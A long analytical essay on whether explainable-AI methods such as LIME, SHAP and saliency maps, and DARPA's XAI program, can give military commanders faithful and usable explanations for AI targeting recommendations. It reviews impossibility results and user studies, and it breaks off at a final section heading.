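# Whether explainable AI can deliver usable explanations to military commanders

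## What DARPA's program set out to give military users

Explainable AI (XAI) means methods intended to let a human user understand why an AI system gave an output and when to rely on it. Armed forces want these methods because they increasingly use decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend targets or actions for a human to accept or reject. Suppose one of these systems marks a building as an enemy command post, and the recommendation reaches the commander. Here, "commander" means the officer who approves or refuses the attack, not the analysts, operators and engineers who also use the software. The screen may show a location, a label, a confidence score and the source evidence (the images, intercepts and reports behind the recommendation). But if a deep neural network produced the label, the screen will not show how the software got from the evidence to the label.

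The pace of recommendations makes this harder to accept. Scott Sullivan, a West Point professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that Israeli officials credited one targeting system, the Gospel, with raising the number of sites available for attack in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day.

### Why a network gives no reasons

A neural network turns an input into numbers and passes them through layers, each of which multiplies and adds the previous layer's results. Training adjusts the multipliers until the final numbers match the right answers on known examples. Ordinary training rewards only the right answer, so the output includes no reason for it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the example of an output that reads "This is a cat (p = 0.93)". Gunning, who managed the program, and Aha, who led its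 evaluation team, wanted the same label accompanied by reasons, such as fur, whiskers and claws.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, use apartment rents to show how quickly the sense of a calculation gets lost. A simple model might set the rent at 2.1 times the area, plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms, plus 500. Anyone can see that a larger apartment costs more. Now put two intermediate quantities between the inputs and the rent:

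- z₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232
- z₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500
- rent = 0.2 × z₁ − 0.4 × z₂ − 125

This multiplies out to 28.6 − 0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms. The second model gives a lower price for a bigger apartment, which few readers would spot from the three lines. The algebra is easy here, but a deep network can have millions of intermediate quantities, and the nonlinear steps between its layers prevent it from being simplified into one short formula.

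One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its computation, like the one-line rent formula. Another is to keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the output. Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score each input by its share in the output. For images, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. A post-hoc explanation can sound plausible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

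### What the commander has to judge

According to Sullivan, the law of armed conflict requires three judgements of a commander. Under the principle of distinction, the commander must decide whether the target is military, which is difficult when a civilian may have lost protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Under proportionality, the commander must decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. These are unlike things, and Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" are possible. Under the rules on precautions, the commander must verify the facts as far as feasible and take constant care to spare civilians.

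Sullivan sees the most promise for AI in distinction, where finding patterns in bulk data helps, and more trouble in proportionality, where the value of an attack shifts with the course of the war. He argues that commanders need explanations because they can hardly verify a target without knowing what information lay behind the recommendation and how the system weighed it. A staff can supply the information as source evidence without explaining the model, so only the weighing requires XAI. If photographs and intercepts establish that a building is a rocket depot, it may matter little how the software ranked it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the commander is relying on the system's weighing and has more need to understand it.

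Sullivan observes that governments have given explainability less weight. NATO made "explainability and traceability" one of six principles for military AI in 2021. Its revised strategy of July 2024 mentions the principle once, and none of the strategy's nine intended outcomes concerns explainability. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023 does not use the word. It calls for methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit, but Sullivan objects that this covers what goes into a model and not the model itself.

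He is right about the wording and perhaps a little hard on both texts. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, still presents the six principles as current. The Declaration also calls for states to train the people who approve the use of AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Officers would learn from such training how a system performs in general, but not why it recommended a particular target.

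### The 2016 call

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out the program's goal in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for proposals dated 10 August 2016. The program was meant to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The agency's program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes these users as "future warfighters".

At a meeting for bidders the next day, Gunning (2016) built his presentation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on six questions that a user might ask a machine: why it did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct an error. The first two concern a single recommendation. To know when a system fails, a user must know how it behaves over many cases, and DARPA wanted its explanations to convey that too.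 DARPA also hoped that users could correct errors, but thought this was beyond most machine learning techniques of the day.

In the call, DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning tended to be the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning charted this trade-off and labelled the chart "notional", meaning that its points did not come from measurements. DARPA responded by funding a range of techniques so that later developers could choose a balance between the two. It suggested three strategies.

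Deep explanation modifies a deep network, or adds another network, to produce explanations along with answers. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN used this approach in EQUAS, a system that answers questions about images and video. Its developers matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the software can use the activity of those neurons to write, for example, that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. EQUAS also highlights the influential parts of the picture, retrieves similar cases from its training data and gives reasons for rejecting other answers. Matching neurons to concepts is an early method related to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal steps by which a neural network reaches an output.

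For its interpretable models strategy, DARPA wanted techniques that learn a more structured or causal model from the start. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, to recognise activities in cooking videos. Users could inspect the model, correct it and add background knowledge. The team also combined these models with neural networks to raise accuracy, so its approach did not rely on interpretable models alone.

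Model induction infers a simpler, approximate model by experimenting on the original without changing it. DARPA's example was LIME, which varies the inputs and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Charles River Analytics, a research contractor, built a system called CAMEL that experiments with concepts a user would recognise. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, it helps to learn that it would have detected the person in brighter clothing, but the system's inputs are pixels, not concepts such as clothing. CAMEL therefore adds or removes concepts and builds a causal model of their effect on the output.

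DARPA was relaxed about whether this approximation was faithful to the system's reasoning. Its call invited bidders to try story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of that reasoning. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA told bidders that an explanation need not persuade the user of its correctness, so long as it gave an understandable rationale.

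Sometimes an agent had no rationale to explain. Druce and colleagues, who worked on CAMEL, trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar. It seemed to dodge its enemies cunningly, but their method could not produce a sensible account of its moves. After much debugging they suspected the agent was at fault, and its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, which in their view made its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". A user deciding whether to rely on the agent would have wanted to know about this memorisation more than the reason for any single move.

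### Teams, measures and changes of plan

Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, each combining machine learning with interface design. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. In an 18-month first phase, the developers would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose themselves. A 30-month second phase would then compare the systems on common problems set by the evaluator.

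Gunning and Aha list five kinds of measure for an explanation's effectiveness:

- explanation goodness, which scores the explanation against set criteria
- satisfaction, which is the user's own rating
- the user's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works, which experimenters test by asking them to predict its behaviour
- performance on the task
- appropriate reliance, meaning that the user accepts the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong

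Users can fail to rely on a system appropriately because of automation bias or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. None of the five measures, as defined, requires a direct check of faithfulness, although an unfaithful explanation should lead to bad predictions. Gunning's 2016 list did not include goodness, and its last entry was the user's ability to correct the system, for "extra credit". The 2019 list omitted this ability, the measure that matched the sixth question.

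Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, report that the program later dropped the common test problems because a variety of approaches across many domains seemed more valuable. With each team working on different problems, nobody could make the planned comparison of which of the three strategies explained best. The evaluators instead built a scoring system that rated how well each team had designed its user studies. The psychology team was also supposed to deliver a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be, but this proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. Developers therefore still had to test explanations on people to find out whether they worked. The program did deliver its open toolkit, XAITK, a public collection of code, papers and reports.

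The assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability also weakened. In his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, who had taken over the program in 2019, cited an image-recognition method as evidence that explanation techniques can raise accuracy. The method, described in *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), starts from ResNet-101, a standard deep network for images. For each of the network's five most likely labels, it finds the patch of the picture that counts most towards that label. It passes the patch to a second network, trained on patches from correctly classified pictures, and shifts the final answer towards labels whose patches look typical. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.4 per cent on bird species, from 86.9 to 88.5 per cent on dog breeds and from 87.5 to about 89 per cent on aircraft variants. Turek's slide gave slightly lower figures for the improved system.

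These gains are evidence against the idea that explanation must reduce accuracy. They do not show that an interpretable model can match a deep one, because Guided Zoom adds a second deep network to the first, and a person cannot follow how either one works. No one in the experiment read the explanations. Gunning and colleagues concluded that training a system to explain itself may help it learn better, though perhaps not in every case.

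### Who the user was

"Warfighters" could mean almost anyone in uniform, but in 2016 DARPA described two specific users. One was an intelligence analyst, who must decide which of an algorithm's finds to pursue and which to dismiss as false alarms. The other was a test operator, who must decide how to use an autonomous system on later missions. The problems the teams chose for the first phase, as Gunning and Aha list them, fit those descriptions loosely at best.

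| Team | Test problems |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Driving, StarCraft II, questions about images, filtering of images and video |
| Charles River Analytics | Atari games, StarCraft II, pedestrian detection, activities in video |
| UCLA | Household robot in virtual reality, simulated driving, scenes from a camera network |
| Oregon State | Real-time strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Simulated drone flights |
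| Carnegie Mellon | Standard learning environments, electrical grid, service robots, educational software |
| SRI International | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Questions about images and video |
| UT Dallas | Activities in laboratory and cooking videos |
| Texas A&M | Social media, news sites, images |
| Rutgers | Images, text collections, film events |

The list does not include an officer approving a strike. The simulated drones come closest to military operations, and the Palo Alto team planned to test its system with drone operators and analysts. Turek's slides include "Commander" on a notional timeline of people who might use explanations, but the users in the slides' two problem domains are an analyst and an operator.

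The work on false alarms has some bearing on a commander's decision, because sorting real detections from mistaken ones resembles judging whether a target is military. But none of the listed problems involved proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, and an experimenter would have had no correct answer to score such a judgement against. Turek treated this as a separate subject in the second half of his slides, on difficult decisions, where he asks, "How do you evaluate decision-making when there is no right answer?"

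The program was also not designed for time pressure or classified information. DARPA told bidders that processing time would not count in the evaluation, that test problems need not relate to defence and that the program would use no classified data. The operator in DARPA's scenario reads the explanation in a review after the mission. Druce and colleagues ruled out real-time explanation because their agents were too complex, and planned to give each user about an hour with the explanations. A commander may have to approve or refuse an attack in much less time, based on classified intelligence that the program's researchers could not have used.

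## How after-the-fact explanation methods work and where they fail

Target-recognition software may come from several vendors, who update it often and may keep its workings secret. Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues therefore favour post-hoc methods that work on any model, so that the explanation software can stay in place when a vendor replaces the model (*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Raytheon, 2022). LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known such methods, need only the ability to run the model, while gradient saliency maps also need access to its internal calculations.

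### Three ways to score the inputs

LIME was DARPA's example of model induction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain the label on an image in five steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
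5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the score from the patches present, using only a few patches.

The last step is to find the simple model that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies. Here f(z) is the real model's score for a copy, g(z′) is the simple model's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors admit that there may be no linear model that fits well if the real one behaves erratically even close to the original image. Patches also cannot explain some predictions. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no particular patch is responsible. In 2016 the method took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network.

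SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's score for the actual case and its score for a reference case. The software switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes. For input i, out of n inputs:

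φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The shares always add up to the whole difference in score. The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so for images the software has to approximate the shares.

A gradient saliency map shows how much a very small change in each pixel would change the score, measured as the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up these derivatives along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image. Grad-CAM uses derivatives with respect to a late layer of the network, where each position still corresponds to a region of the picture, so it highlights broad areas rather than fine detail.

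### A false radio report

In an invented example, two systems score sites as possible command posts based on whether each site has a vehicle and whether it has a radio link. The AND system gives a high score only if both are present, while the OR system needs just one.

| Vehicle | Radio link | AND system | OR system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
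| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a site has both a vehicle and a radio link, and the reference case is an empty site. In the AND system, the vehicle adds nothing if it is counted first and 0.8 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.4. In the OR system, it adds 0.8 if counted first and nothing if counted second, which also averages 0.4. The radio link gets 0.4 in both systems too, so the commander sees the same explanation from each.

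When the staff learn that the radio report was false, the AND system's score falls to 0.1 and the OR system's stays at 0.9. The commander needed to know whether the recommendation depended on that report, and two scores of 0.4 don't show that. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them. Feature attributions, including saliency maps, are the first kind.

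Shapley values give the inputs the same scores in both systems because they split joint effects equally. In the AND system, neither input adds anything alone and the pair adds 0.8, so each input gets 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. In the OR system, each input adds 0.8 alone, but the pair also adds only 0.8, which is 0.8 less than the two separate effects combined. Each input therefore gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises this kind of equal split and proposes a method that reports interactions separately. That would distinguish the two systems, although with 20 inputs there would already be 190 pairs to report.

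The result also depends on the reference case. If the reference is a site where the vehicle is already present, the vehicle gets 0 in the AND system and the radio link gets the full 0.8. In the OR system, both get 0. These scores answer the commander's question only for someone who knows which reference the software used.

LIME has a similar hidden setting, the weight it gives each combination of inputs. If it weights all four combinations equally, both inputs get 0.4 in both systems, as with SHAP. If each missing input cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, both inputs get 0.64 in the AND system and 0.16 in the OR system. Focusing more narrowly on the actual case therefore helps tell the two systems apart, but the user would have to know about the weights to interpret the numbers.

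It would be simpler to delete the radio report and run the system again.

### What an attribution can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference in output from the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's score reflects only that input's effect. For any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these methods cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing when a user wants to know whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all near the actual case.

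The proof changes a model's behaviour far from the actual case while keeping its behaviour near the case fixed. The attribution depends on both, so these changes can give it any value. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways near the case and still have the same attribution.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to answer both questions from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods because the experiment treated single pixels as inputs, while people who look at saliency maps care about regions.

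The paper's alternative is to change the input and query the model directly. With about 20,000 runs, this method would detect a model's dependence on ten pixels that might contain a watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Testing a single yes-or-no input, such as the radio report, takes one run.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. In the paper's tests, the order of two inputs with equal effects flipped about half the time. This matters for intelligence, where signs of the same activity tend to appear together.

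### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction in practice. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on about 95 per cent of the most important patches, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. Practitioners who were shown conflicting explanations either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking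 a favourite method, or did not know what to do in 86 per cent of their responses.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each result. I doubt a commander would have time for the checklist, but an engineer could use it to choose a method whose assumptions fit the commander's question.

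In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined explanations given by someone who has something to gain from them. Their example is a bank that must justify refusing a loan. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, so it can find a combination that is hard to contest without lying to the applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, yet SHAP gave different explanations for one of those shared predictions. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

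The objection is weaker in an operations room, because a commander and the staff who run the software mostly want the same thing. It is stronger when a vendor is trying to pass an acceptance test, or when an armed force has to account for a strike to outside investigators.

### Testing saliency maps

For images, a saliency map can look right and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. Integrated Gradients fell in between, because the signs of its scores were scrambled but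 a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture.

In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the earlier results for particular methods, finding that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method may therefore fail because the test pictures are easy, with one obvious object in each. Passing shows only that the map responds to the model, which is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

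A more demanding test removes the highlighted regions and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied this test to seven saliency methods on breast scans, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. When the regions were blacked out, the best method scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When the regions were instead blocked inside the network's calculations, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Blacking out regions probably hid this difference because black squares are unlike anything in the training data and disrupt the network's output wherever they fall. The leading method also changed with the procedure. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the ranking may not carry over to better models. Even so, a vendor's claim that a map has passed a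 faithfulness test means little without the details of the test.

### Target recognition

Automatic target recognition software searches sensor data for objects such as aircraft and vehicles and classifies them. In the Raytheon paper, analysts check the software's results and nominate targets. Stramandinoli's team argued that LIME and SHAP serve these analysts poorly because the methods rank pixels, while analysts think in terms of parts such as wings and engines. Methods based on such concepts have drawbacks too. Some need people to label examples of each concept, and others find concepts automatically but may pick ones that nobody recognises.

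The team also built a prototype using satellite pictures of aircraft. They trained a stand-in network to count engines and applied Grad-CAM to it. Some of the resulting heat maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, as an analyst would hope. Others highlighted a single wing, or the edge of the picture with hardly any of the aircraft. For a network that counted tail fins, few maps had any clear hot spots. The paper shows selected maps and gives no failure rate, so readers can't tell how often these failures happen.

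The stand-in is itself a problem because its maps describe how it works, not how the vendor's model works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that two models can give nearly the same answers for different reasons. For example, one model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record, and a second could imitate it closely by using race, which is correlated with both.

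Networks that identify vehicles in radar images can rely on the background. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A network trained on the full images identified 99.1 per cent correctly. One trained on images with the vehicle blanked out identified 73.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because the way the images were collected made the background informative. Shaya also tested networks in unfamiliar surroundings, using a newer set of images of civilian vehicles. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent for networks trained on full images and 30.8 per cent for those trained on the vehicle alone, so learning from the background had reduced accuracy.

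Saliency maps helped to expose this fault. Shaya cites earlier researchers who applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy on MSTAR and found that the network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. But *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) attributes similar maps to a defect in Grad-CAM, and proposes a replacement that highlights the target more cleanly. If the network is using the background, the cleaner map is less faithful. An analyst looking at a single map cannot tell whether the network or Grad-CAM is at fault. Removing part of the image and measuring accuracy, as Shaya does, gives a much firmer answer.

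### Finding faults, or avoiding the problem

The best case for post-hoc methods is that they help engineers find faults in a model. Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted it at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the fault was easy to spot once highlighted, but finding such faults is a real use. A commander with one recommendation and one map can't examine hundreds of cases, form a suspicion and test it, as an engineer can.

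Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also rejects DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent in accuracy, and understanding the results helped her team correct the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, repeats her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

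Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. Interpretable models are harder to build from pixels. Her main image example is a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes from its training data. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it uses these similarity scores to choose the label. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched two heads but not always why.

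*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image model with built-in explanations, given patch by patch. Its maps change when the weights are randomised, as they should. But they still show only where the model found its evidence, not how it used it. Rudin made the same complaint about saliency maps, where the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look nearly identical on the same photograph of a dog.

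A targeting system could combine the two approaches. A deep network would detect the vehicle in the image, and a short, readable rule would combine that detection with the radio report and other intelligence. The commander could see at once whether the rule joined its inputs with AND or OR, and how a false radio report would affect the recommendation. The detection would remain opaque, and engineers would have to test it for shortcuts, such as using the radar background, before anyone relied on it.

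## What explanations have done for the people who used them

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping a commander. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people using different measures, but success on one measure is weak evidence of success on another. Four of DARPA's measures matter most here: satisfaction, prediction of the system's behaviour, appropriate reliance, and performance on the task, which for a commander would improve if more real command posts and fewer homes were attacked.

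An officer might learn that a system marks any building with a large antenna as a command post and still not know whether a particular building is one. Relying on the system appropriately matters more, but even that adds nothing if the officer would have made the same decisions without it.

### DARPA's 12,700 participants

The teams in DARPA's program tested explanations on about 12,700 people. According to Turek, researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part alone, on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

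Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations could therefore help a commander, who faces hard targeting decisions and most needs to catch the system's errors, but who may have little time to read them. Turek's slide gives no effect sizes and cites only a May 2019 evaluation of the program's first phase.

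People who use an explainable system can end up better at predicting its answers than at judging the case themselves. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that detects collapsed lungs in medical images and explains its answers with examples of what it has learned. Radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the lung had collapsed. Their knowledge of the software is useful for testing it, but the patient needs a correct diagnosis.

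### Describing a system and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested four designs on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied AI. Participants watched a software agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four places to attack. The agent had learned by trial and error, with points as its reward. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with "reward bars", and the fourth saw the game with both. The bars showed how many points the agent expected from each possible attack, divided by source, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

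At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the choice and the explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none. The bars also helped some participants notice that the agent wrongly expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars.

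The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved during the session. On three decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. In one of these, the agent simply attacked the weakest enemy. A participant without explanations guessed this, while some with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although participants had at least eight minutes for each decision.

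The Oregon State team came to think that people needed a procedure for working through explanations. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises and operations. In this version, a facilitator first describes the setting and the agent's goal. For each decision under review, the user considers what should happen, watches what does, explains why, and writes down what to learn from it. The review ends with general lessons about the agent.

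The team tested the procedure with experienced players of strategy games. The agent in this test planned ahead, and its explanations showed the future moves it had considered. All participants saw the same explanations, but only some used the procedure. Those who used it filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the agent's ten known reasoning flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

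Because both groups had the explanations, the improvement came from the review procedure. An armed force could use such reviews during exercises to learn where a system fails. They are too slow for a commander who has to approve a strike. The test also did not measure whether people who found the flaws then made better decisions.

### Choosing when to use the AI

Two other DARPA projects came closer to measuring decisions. For one, the Palo Alto Research Center built COGLE, in which simulated drones deliver supplies to military units in the mountains. The user must choose the better of two AI-controlled drones for each mission. Written explanations compare what the drones would do and show why one is more capable, and maps mark the risks along the way. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) reports that explanations shown after each choice had "only a small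 effect" in teaching people to pick the better drone themselves.

The COGLE team concluded that on tasks with many interacting factors, explanations would be more useful before the decision than after it. A commander would see them before deciding, so the small effect does not rule out a larger benefit in an operations room. But it suggests that officers will not learn to judge a complex system well just by reading its explanations afterwards.

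The results at Charles River Analytics were better. Druce and colleagues recruited people who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. Each player defended a base with two groups of marines and could let an AI control one of them. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks, according to hidden rules. Under one rule, it stopped shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

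The players began with what the researchers call "impressively wrong" mental models. Some saw a few failures and dismissed the AI as terrible. Others thought it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. A commander could easily make the same mistake about a real system, whose errors may not resemble those of a tired or careless analyst.

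With explanations, the players understood the AI better and scored higher. They learned when to leave it switched off, and some moved their own marines to lure enemies out of the area that triggered a failure. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. This is the best evidence from the three projects that explanations can improve both reliance and results, but the conditions were favourable. The team had simplified the game after an earlier version was too complex to explain in the planned hour. The planted faults followed rules that could each be stated in a sentence, and an experimenter led each player through the explanations, which the player read aloud.

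### How future officers treat advice

Cadets are more like commanders than gamers are, although the two experiments here tested advice without explanations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a test in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets could change their answer after hearing the opinion of an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong. The paper compares them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and took the same test.

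On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The estimates for trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that their training may be the reason. However, the experiment could not isolate the effect of training, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

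The paper also reports high algorithm aversion, with cadets failing to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its total for the cadets is 516, which is close to the number of easy trials with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the total includes trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right, the calculation has counted agreement with the AI as aversion.

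The cadets switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. A sentence about testing therefore changed how much they relied on the adviser, without any explanation of how it worked. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, but outside the experiment it would often be sensible to rely more on a tested system.

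*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers watched video clips of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops and decided whether to shoot him with a simulated gun. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none. In one series, the trainees made more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, which means they shot people they should have spared. Labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly, although a correct label could have helped them.

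Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which gave them a reason to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The evidence behind a commander's list of targets, by contrast, may include thousands of intercepted messages that nobody can check at a glance.

### *Black Box Warfare*

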